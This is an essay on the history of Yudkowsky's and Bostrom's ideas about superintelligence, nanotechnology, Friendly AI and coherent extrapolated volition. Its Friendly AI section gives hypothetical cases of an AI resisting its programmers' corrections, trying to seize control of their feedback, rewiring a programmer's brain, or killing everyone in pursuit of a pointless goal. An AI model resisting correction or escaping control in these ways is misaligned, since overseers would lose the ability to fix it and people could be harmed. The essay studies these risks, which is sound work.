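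In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%. He expected nanowar before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to succeed. Under those conditions, he wrote, he could not be "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". Den Otter objected that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he considered fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underestimated the Powers. He compared the two dangers to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". His own solution was to wait out the trouble on Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. That plan did not address humanity's survival, but he had noticed that a superintelligence built to save people from nanotechnology might be more dangerous than nanotechnology itself.

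### *The Plan to Singularity*

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the argument into a programme of work. He argued that, to succeed, people had to create an AI before nanotechnology arrived. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and so prevented a Singularity for good.

To find the deadline he used what he called "CRNS time", for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the year in which a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies on the list came along to help. His guesses were as follows:

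| Technology | Expected year at current rates |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind with a computer | 2020 |
| Useful work by people whose brains doctors had modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started from Drexler's expectation, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. He at first gave a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments.

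On these figures, AI would arrive ten years too late and uploading thirty. He thought more money could speed up AI enough to close the gap, because it mainly needed programmers and computers. Uploading would be harder to accelerate. He therefore set a target of 2005 to 2010 for a seed AI, preferably 2005. He did not predict success by then, but he thought nobody could count on having until 2020 to build one.

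He admitted that he found it hard to picture in detail how nanowar would come about, but he expected powerful organisations to rush the military uses and then blackmail or attack each other, while individuals tried to seize the weapons for themselves. Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, which is in the Foresight Institute's archive, had helped convince him. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that self-copying or fully automated arms factories would not. Two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the other. Once both were heavily armed and their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

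Yudkowsky wanted to gain ten years by creating an AI industry that would grow as fast as the Web had. Volunteers would write the core of the AI, Aicore, as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve. He compared this core to the Web's shared standards, which a few people had designed and millions had then used to publish content. The first products would be modest tools to help programmers find errors. He wrote that computing made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would pay for anything that made software cheaper. Their money and improvements would then help build better AI, and a final project would eventually run the seed AI on rented supercomputers.

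Yudkowsky's best guess was that about $100,000 would get the work started, and that $300,000 should be available to sustain it for at least three years. The money would support two programmers, with Yudkowsky writing Aicore and the other writing a new programming language called Flare. He knew of at least three people who might help part-time even if there was no funding.

He preferred that the public not hear much about this until later. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought supporters should oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. Some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

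He also planned for losing the race. He proposed that some people survive in space stations, out of the line of fire, and that programmers design in advance a crude seed AI for nanotechnological computers, whose enormous speed would make up for its stupidity. He thought that if a nuclear war came first, safely stored records of AI research might help the survivors do better next time.

### The missing branch

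In an appendix, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between plans by their expected value. In his example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while another gives a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of a Singularity.

He didn't assign values to these futures. Suppose a Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*x*, and a future with neither is worth 0. Then:

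value of A1 = 0.5 − 0.3*x*

value of A2 = 0.45 − 0.2*x*

A1 raises the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten. It is therefore the better choice only if *x* is below 0.5, meaning that nanowar is less than half as bad as a Singularity is good.

The example leaves out the possibility that the Singularity goes badly. Suppose this has probability *q*, and that a good Singularity is worth 1 and a bad one −1. The average value is then (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, and A1 is the better choice only if *x* is below 0.5(1 − 2*q*). This threshold is 0.4 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.25 when *q* is 0.25. When *q* is 0.5, the threshold is zero, so no extra risk of nanowar is worth taking.

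Yudkowsky considered whether some Singularities might be nicer than others. He wrote that even if uploaded humans were likely to be kinder than AIs, supporters of uploading should not sabotage AI research, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He did not ask in this passage whether a Singularity could be worse than no Singularity.

He could have defended the omission by arguing that a future with neither outcome would not last. Suppose the values are rescaled so that extinction is worth 0 and a good Singularity is worth 1, and a world that has had neither has the 30% chance of survival he estimated in March 1999. A1 is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.56, which is barely more than A2 at 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 0.555. If every Singularity, early or late, has the same chance of killing everyone, both totals shrink by the same proportion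 and A1 stays ahead.

Including the missing branch changes which plan is better if people can use extra time to make the Singularity safer. If an early Singularity has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a later one only 10%, the slower plan, A2, is worth about 0.410, slightly more than A1 at about 0.404. Yudkowsky could safely omit the branch only if, as he had argued against Bostrom in 1998, preparation could not make a superintelligence more moral.

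He also warned readers not to rely on this kind of calculation when small changes in the numbers would alter the advice. Anyone facing the choice in his example would have to heed that warning.

### An institute to build it

The plan called for a nonprofit to collect donations and pay programmers. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (September 1999), Yudkowsky had warned the list not to take his questions about founding one as a promise. He was very reluctant to be the founder because he thought he lacked the personality for it and wanted to work on the AI.

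Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000 and lists three founders: Yudkowsky, the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the money. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the original purpose as accelerating the development of AI, which fits what Yudkowsky wrote at the time.

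The Institute dropped much of the plan almost at once. In a note at the top of the document, Yudkowsky wrote that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He said that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private research team would do the work instead of open-source volunteers. He kept the old strategy as a fallback.

In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in April that gifts to the Singularity Institute were now tax-deductible for American donors. His longer notice for Foresight's readers, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, still gave the Institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly, though the Institute had by then added "Friendly AI", the design of benevolent goals, to its subjects.

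### Bill Joy's opposite conclusion

While Yudkowsky was revising his plan, a much better-known programmer, Bill Joy, started from similar fears and asked people to stop. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference.

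Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought they were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that, for the first time, accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" (quoted in a news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute). Yudkowsky had said nearly the same about a world with more than a hundred nanotechnology powers. Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

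Joy and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a ban could work and about AI, which Joy counted among the three threats and Yudkowsky considered the only way out. In March 2000, as Joy's essay was becoming public, Yudkowsky wished another member luck in preventing nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run. He asked policymakers to speed up the development of nanocomputers as much as possible and to hold off nanowar for a couple of years after their invention. He wanted at least 10^17 operations a second for his AI, and 10,000 times more if he had to use brute force to make up for clumsy programming. But nanocomputers would come out of the same research as the weapons, so this policy could also have brought nanowar closer.

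Other futurists also rejected relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More praised Joy's courage in stating his fears publicly but called his proposal unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had thought about these technologies for years. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He accepted narrow limits, such as Foresight's proposal that nobody build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

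Ten years later, the Singularity Institute was still responding to Joy. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. The paper favored building an AI with reliably benevolent motives instead.

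The precedent Joy cited partly supports this objection, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. But the objection is strongest against a permanent ban. An agreement that some countries violated, but that still delayed the dangerous technologies by ten years, would have been valuable to anyone who could use those years to prepare.

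### The dates in hindsight

Nobody had built Drexler's molecular machines by 2010, or by 2020, the end of the period to which Yudkowsky had assigned a 95% probability. Drexler also changed his mind about how such manufacturing would work. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that the fear of runaway replicators was excessive, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). They argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) also reported. Their argument addresses accidents but does little to address deliberate attack, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had considered the real problem since 1997.

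His estimate for AI was much closer. No AI of 2020 could redesign itself, but by 2026 AI agents were doing a good part of the research at the leading companies. AI therefore overtook nanotechnology without the Institute's help, and the deadline that had justified the hurry never arrived. Drexler's supporters would have expected the nanotechnology date to be the more reliable one. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply from a supporter of nanotechnology who had worked in AI, repeats Drexler's rule that people can predict new engineering fairly safely but not new science, and nanotechnology was supposed to be engineering.

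Yudkowsky kept nanotechnology in his later warnings but changed who controls it. He now describes an AI that invents molecular nanotechnology and uses it to kill everyone, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical examination of the idea.

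## How Eliezer Yudkowsky came to see AI as the main danger

Yudkowsky changed his mind in steps between 2000 and 2004. He first accepted that programmers would have to work on an AI's goals, then that he did not know how to do this, and finally that it was harder than building the AI. The fullest account is his series of autobiographical essays from 2008. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. Texts from the time mostly support his account, and where they differ, they usually show his younger self in a better light than he remembered.

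### A question about a donor

In 2000 Yudkowsky still thought that a superintelligence would do whatever was right, and that if nothing was right, nothing would be lost. On this view, nobody had a legitimate reason to oppose his project. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how this reasoning was upset by the thought that some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless.

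Yudkowsky's premises allowed him to ignore these people, because in a meaningless world there would be nothing right about respecting anyone's wishes. But they had a reason to oppose his project now and support one that would spare them, and that conflict could do harm even if life did have meaning. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not come to regret it, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it found none of its own.

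Yudkowsky thought this was a small repair, but it mattered because he had to think for the first time about what programmers would put into the machine.

His earlier writings fit this date but give a different reason. In 2004 he wrote that he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder" at sixteen and not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty, an age he reached in September 1999. In a footnote from 2001, he said he gave up relying on objective morality when he realized that a mind might need some "seed content" to find it. That is, even if there is a true morality, an AI might discover it only if it starts with some of the right ideas. Bostrom had urged him in 1998 to give the machine good starting values, so Yudkowsky was conceding a large part of their argument to Bostrom.

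### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) gave his first technical answer to the danger from AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute published on 15 June 2001. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, from the point where it can make real-world plans, however advanced it later becomes. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI staying stupid or believing something false.

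Yudkowsky divided the work of making AI friendly into content, acquisition and structure. Content is which decisions count as friendly, acquisition is how the AI learns this, and structure is what makes it want to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Researchers would need to solve learning anyway to build an intelligent machine, and a machine that wanted to be friendly could correct its programmers' mistakes about content.

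An AI has a reason to defend whatever goals it starts with. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, it will later pursue only the other two. That outcome is worse according to its present goals, so it resists.

Yudkowsky's solution, which he called "external reference semantics", was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself. A correction from the programmers then counts as evidence. For example, suppose an AI is 90% sure that it has understood an instruction. Checking first loses 1 unit of value if it understood correctly and saves 100 if it didn't, so the expected value of checking is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1, or 9.1. If the AI were certain, the expected value would be −1 and it would go ahead without checking.

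He illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first version it refuses to be corrected, because correction would mean fewer copies. In the second it wants the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. In the third it accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth it remembers having been wrong before, so it asks the programmer before acting.

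Yudkowsky saw that making an AI uncertain about its goals would not be enough. If the programmers' words simply turn a goal up or down, the AI has a reason to seize control of whatever produces the words, even if the setting is called a "probability". The AI has to treat the words as evidence about something else. He proposed that it should see its own goals as the result of a chain of causes, any of which could have gone wrong. The chain runs back through the programmers' intentions to the ways of thinking people use to choose between moralities. The AI would try to reach the conclusion the programmers would have reached without their mistakes.

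He also wanted to keep any one programmer's opinions out of the result. He divided a person into features that all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs, and he wanted the AI to be based on the first two. He expected that if the AI combined the shared features of all humanity, selfish wishes would cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another. He compared this to two children dividing a candy bar, where one wants all of it and the other wants to share it evenly. The fair answer is half each, not the three-quarters that the greedier child would get if they met halfway between their demands.

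Selfishness might well cancel out in this way, but a widely shared prejudice, such as most people's dislike of the same small minority, would remain.

### The hurry that remained

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", and had not admitted any important mistake. This is too harsh on himself, since by June 2001 he regarded objective morality as only one possibility. He also called AI an existential risk, using a term from a paper that Bostrom published the next year, and wrote that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity".

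Yudkowsky was right, though, that he had not slowed down. In the chapter on policy, he argued that Friendly AI should come as soon as computers were powerful enough, partly because of the race with nanotechnology. He also argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. If the world waited, less capable people would become able to build AI, and eventually someone might create one by accident.

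This plan depended on Yudkowsky's estimate that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If so, a careful team would lose very little time to a careless one and could hope to win. But if friendliness takes more work than the rest of the AI, the careful team will probably lose, and racing makes matters worse.

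He also warned against panic. He wrote that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may reject a definite 20% risk in favour of a supposed 5% chance of escaping entirely and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. That choice is far worse, because it carries an 85.5% chance of extinction. The comparison favours pressing ahead only if a careful AI project really is the 20% option, which he had no way of knowing.

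The Institute's plans changed less than its vocabulary. Yudkowsky recalled that it still planned to start writing code as soon as it had the money, and that he still thought secrecy was for villains. In 2001 he wrote that the Institute "was created in the belief" that Friendly AI was the best challenge to confront first, although it had been founded less than a year earlier to speed up AI.

### The turning point

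The largest change in his thinking came from a science-fiction story that he never finished. Earlier in 2002, he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two processes as opposites because evolution can't plan ahead as people do. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his plans for AI followed the human mind too closely. He answered that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to build.

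In the story, an imaginary physical effect forced a certain outcome, and therefore also the earlier events that led to it. Like evolution and human intelligence, the effect made a narrow range of futures far more likely than they would otherwise have been, even though it did not think or evolve. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an "optimization process".

This changed his idea of what a goal is. A process that steers the world toward an outcome need not ask whether it should, or realize that its makers meant something else, though people easily imagine a mind doing so. A thermostat set to 73 degrees does not consider whether 73 is the right temperature, and it works just as well set to 50. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence could likewise steer toward anything. His 1996 argument, in which a mind questions its goals until it finds one that justifies itself, relied on a humanlike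 habit that a machine might not have.

He then concluded that his 1997 design would "definitely, no two ways about it", have killed everyone for nothing. He thought that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain fully why, but it was probably because he had designed the AI to prepare for a goal it had yet to discover. Computers and energy are useful for nearly any goal, so the AI would have kept collecting them, and would never have stopped if there was no goal to discover. In 1998, however, he had expected a machine that found all goals worthless to become inactive.

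The central idea was less new than he remembered. *Creating Friendly AI* had already defined goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that "leads the world towards a particular state", with a thermostat as the example. But when he asked in the same paper whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he replied, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" He was thinking of ambition and selfishness, which evolution gave to people and would not give to a machine. After 2002 he thought nearly any goal would be dangerous, including one that a well-meaning programmer had given the AI.

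In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates the realization to late 2002. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the page by Yudkowsky and Ruby that introduces the series, puts it in 2003. He was using the new way of thinking in arguments by May 2003, so the realization came no later than that.

Yudkowsky responded by stopping. He decided that he had to say "I'm not ready", which was hard because donors and other researchers respected people who wrote code, or at least said they were ready to. He had also been comparing himself with his rivals, even though the best project in the world might not be good enough. A mailing-list post he wrote in December 2004 supports this part of his later testimony. In it, he said that being the best "counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate".

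### A small target

Under the new view, failure was the normal result. A superintelligence can steer toward an enormous number of possible futures, and people would want to live in only a tiny fraction of them. In most of the others, it uses matter and energy for other purposes, without any hostility toward humans. Someone who builds such a machine without understanding how its design determines its goals is therefore likely to bring about a future people would not want.

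In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky used this point against people who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so even if ten principles captured the first ten perfectly, the machine would ignore numbers 11 to 245. If a good future depends on 245 things, and programmers have an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁴⁵, or about 8.5%. At 90% each, it is about six in a trillion. If the AI could reliably work out all but ten of them itself, the programmers would have to get only those ten right, and a 99% chance on each would give them about a 90% chance of success.

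This calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal and that mistakes are independent, and both assumptions are questionable. An AI that learned from people might pick up many human values together, or miss them together. A count of possible futures also gives no probability by itself, because programmers don't choose among them at random. With enough skill, they could bring about a good future even if few of the possible ones are good. Yudkowsky would have agreed, but he thought that nobody yet knew how to do this. When he told other would-be AI builders how few of the possible futures were good, they asked how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery.

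In May 2003, Yudkowsky argued with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, who wanted machines to value human happiness and learn to recognize it from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. The AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, so tests might not reveal the problem.

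Hibbard's answer, which appears in Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories*, was that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiling faces. He was surely right about that, but the machine could know that a mannequin is not a person and still prefer mannequins if its training had given it a goal that they satisfy. Yudkowsky showed that examples of smiling people don't rule out such a goal, but not that a machine trained on them would be likely to acquire it.

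### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a new account of what a Friendly AI should be for. He now divided the work of building one into keeping its goal stable while it rewrites itself, choosing a goal worth having, and designing a system "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called the last the hard part. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is mainly about choosing the goal, which he warned readers was the part people most enjoyed arguing about.

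Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him. In a harder example, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI should not count the murder among the things he wants.

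Such predictions become less trustworthy the further they go, and Yudkowsky named three ways of measuring this:

- **Spread:** how unpredictable the person's future wishes are.
- **Muddle:** how far the wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance:** how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI would act where people's predicted wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

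Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would work out what humanity wanted and could then replace itself with something else. He did not intend it as a permanent government. He considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. To check that the plan was fair, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and he decided to follow the advice he would give them.

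In the same essay he judged that his 2001 theory was "not even close" to right, although he could see the beginnings of the new model in it. One difference is that in 2001 he had wanted to combine human nature as it is, while in 2004 he asked what people would want to become. A more important difference concerns the programmers' mistakes. He had written that the "whole point" of the 2001 design was an AI that could tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error". But an AI repairs its goals in the right direction only if it already wants the right kind of repair, and the programmers have to get that part right themselves.

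By 2004 Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity included combining methods without knowing why they work. That December he wrote that he yearned for the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He also now thought that a Friendly AI was harder to build than a self-improving AI that would kill everyone, which overturned the estimate behind his earlier hurry.

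The new proposal had serious gaps. Nobody knew whether people's wishes would converge, and Yudkowsky admitted that different ways of extrapolating them might lead to different stable results, so the programmers' choices could still shape the whole future. He found a confusion in the essay two days after writing it, and said he might scrap the idea in 2005.

### Losing humanity and losing the future

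One date in the 2008 essays seems to conflict with the record. Yudkowsky recalled that before the nanotechnology debate, which he placed in 1997 or 1998, he had thought only individual lives were at stake. But in December 1996 he had already allowed that the Powers might destroy humanity.

If superintelligent beings replaced humanity, intelligence would survive, but nothing would survive a nanotechnology war that sterilized the Earth. In 1996 Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent beings would replace humanity only if it was right to do so, so he did not count that as a disaster. The idea that a superintelligence might survive and do nothing worthwhile came later.

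| Possible future | What survives | Yudkowsky's view in 1996 | His view after 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent beings replace people and do something worthwhile | Other minds | Acceptable, if it was right | Very unlikely to happen by accident |
| A war with nanotechnology sterilizes the Earth | Nothing | Not yet a serious worry | Still a danger |
| A superintelligence kills everyone and pursues something pointless | A machine | Impossible | The normal result of careless AI |

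The accounts are consistent, except that "individual lives" is still an odd description of the death of a whole species. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he believed the Singularity itself was invulnerable, because it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

He also came to value people differently. In 1998 he had been willing to lose humanity, but in 2004 he wanted to protect "six billion lives and futures" and planned to base the AI's goals on human wishes. He still cared about the future that had excited him as a teenager, with its "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives", but he now thought that the people alive in 2004 had what was needed to make it worth having.

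Yudkowsky also continued to expect an intelligence explosion. In December 2004 he criticized an essay by another list member, Justin Corwin, who hoped to persuade investors that AI could make money for some years before it changed everything. Yudkowsky replied that those years might never come. An AI might become able to improve itself and then go "FOOM", perhaps because its owners had spent its first profits on a bigger computer. Corwin has been right about the sequence so far. AI companies have earned large revenues for several years and spent much of that money on bigger computers, and progress has sped up without the sudden leap that Yudkowsky described.

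### From opposing regulation to demanding a halt

Yudkowsky stopped his own project, but that did not stop anyone else's. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised this problem in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness beforehand was unlikely to be the first to build one. He also expected that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both can be right, in which case the only remedy is for everyone to wait.

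In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected the idea of requiring AI to be friendly by law. He argued that legislators would choose rules that sounded plausible, such as unbreakable Asimov laws. He compared such a requirement to a law that programmers must write well-organized code, which would produce code that only looked well organized. He also rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies, saying that there was no "we" who could do it. He expected computers to keep improving, which would put AI within reach of rogue states, then smaller groups, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". He asked anyone who thought the world could stop making better computers to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test.

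In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds, and said nobody had ever done so. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. That is a good reason to look for a law, but it does not show that any particular law would work.

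Yudkowsky's realization about AI did not change his mind about government. In 2008 he still thought his old warnings about regulation were mostly true, though he now considered his old hopes for science and private industry "equally wrongheaded". The Institute's 2010 paper argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce. As late as June 2022, he wrote in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that restraint by all the leading developers would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

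In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 the Institute, by then called MIRI, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had begun by trying to speed up AI, and it now works for an international agreement to stop it.

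Yudkowsky could make this change without coming to trust officials' judgment, because a regulator can enforce a ban by finding the computers, while licensing safe AI requires knowing which designs are safe. Enforcing a ban became more practical after 2001, as the most powerful AI systems came to need thousands of specialized chips that only a few factories can make, rather than the basement computer he had imagined. A limit on chips is specific and enforceable enough to meet his challenge to Hibbard.

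In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour improves, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can reliably tell what goals it has ended up with. The target is still small, as Yudkowsky held in 2002, but the reason for missing it is new, because in the early 2000s he had expected programmers to design the goals directly.

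The book calls for a treaty that would bring powerful chips under international monitoring, and suggests a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips. It would also ban research into more efficient methods, because these would let people do more with fewer chips. Yudkowsky has suggested using the delay to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problem before anyone tried again. He already liked that idea in December 2002, when he offered to share his thoughts on human enhancement with anyone who could find at least $100 million a year to begin the work.

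### What his record is worth

In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader using the name Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued at greater length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky's judgment given his record, including his forecast of disaster from nanotechnology.

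The critics' best point is that Yudkowsky reached his present warning about AI by much the same kind of reasoning that led to his earlier mistakes. He was sure that a superintelligence would be moral, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He reached both conclusions by argument, with little chance to test them, and he defended the first for years against people who turned out to have the better case.

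In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky thought his mistake had been to go ahead on a best guess when he did not understand the problem. "No, you don't use the best concepts you can use at the time", he wrote in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He thought he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. On this view, his record is a reason to distrust anyone who is confident about building a superintelligence, as he once was, and the people who want to build one have to show that it is safe.

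That is a good defence of caution, but it does not justify near-certainty that everyone will die. If nobody knows how to aim, success is doubtful, but it is also hard to say how doubtful. Favouring delay requires much less confidence, and someone who gave Yudkowsky's view only one chance in ten could still do so. Even if a superintelligence would end all death, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

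Yudkowsky's argument in the 1990s also led to the same advice at almost any probability, and it was wrong because he had left out a possibility. The case for a halt could be wrong for the same reason if it leaves out the possibility that only careful developers would obey. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2001 that a ban would give the advantage to "noncompliant nations or factions".

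## Nick Bostrom's argument from cosmic expansion to caution

Yudkowsky began to fear superintelligence only after he stopped believing it would be moral. Bostrom never believed this, so he could become worried without changing his mind. He kept the Extropians' hopes for very long lives, greater minds and the settlement of the universe, and he argued that anyone who shares those hopes should care most about humanity surviving long enough to fulfil them.

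### From the mailing list to the journals

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traces Bostrom's later work to ideas he encountered when he joined the transhumanists. He shared their view that progress was speeding up. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), he wrote that scientific knowledge was doubling every 10 to 20 years, and he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at predicting what would come next.

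In February 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians list about the World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with David Pearce. *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998) gives its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The association, later renamed Humanity+, never achieved this, but Bostrom did get several of the list's favourite questions into academic journals.

One of them was when superhuman AI would arrive. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) says that a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or lab-grown brain tissue, but not a company or the scientific community, because these are worse than one person at many tasks. To estimate the hardware that human-level AI would need, Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second.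 Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by studying the retina. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

A supercomputer passed Moravec's figure by 2005. Bostrom's predictions about software were less accurate. He made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy it. He also doubted that backpropagation, a way of training artificial neural networks, would work for large ones, but developers now use it to train the leading AI models. In 2008 he added that he had only been presenting the case for an early date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

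Bostrom wrote little about danger in this paper. He called the question of whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would never harm people "a contentious topic", and predicted that people would probably build them even without a guarantee. Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman and Anders Sandberg, all regulars on the list, had commented on drafts. By that December, Bostrom was urging Yudkowsky to build moral drives into any superintelligence.

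### *Existential Risks*

In April 2001, Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He then posted a longer version and asked Foresight's readers for comments (*Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*). The final paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), defines an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

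The second half of that definition reflects transhumanist hopes. If people lived comfortably for a million years but never developed technology much beyond today's, many environmentalists would call that a success. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster because humanity would never have reached its potential. Giving up technology therefore could not make humanity safe from existential disaster as he defined it.

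He sorted the disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out suddenly.
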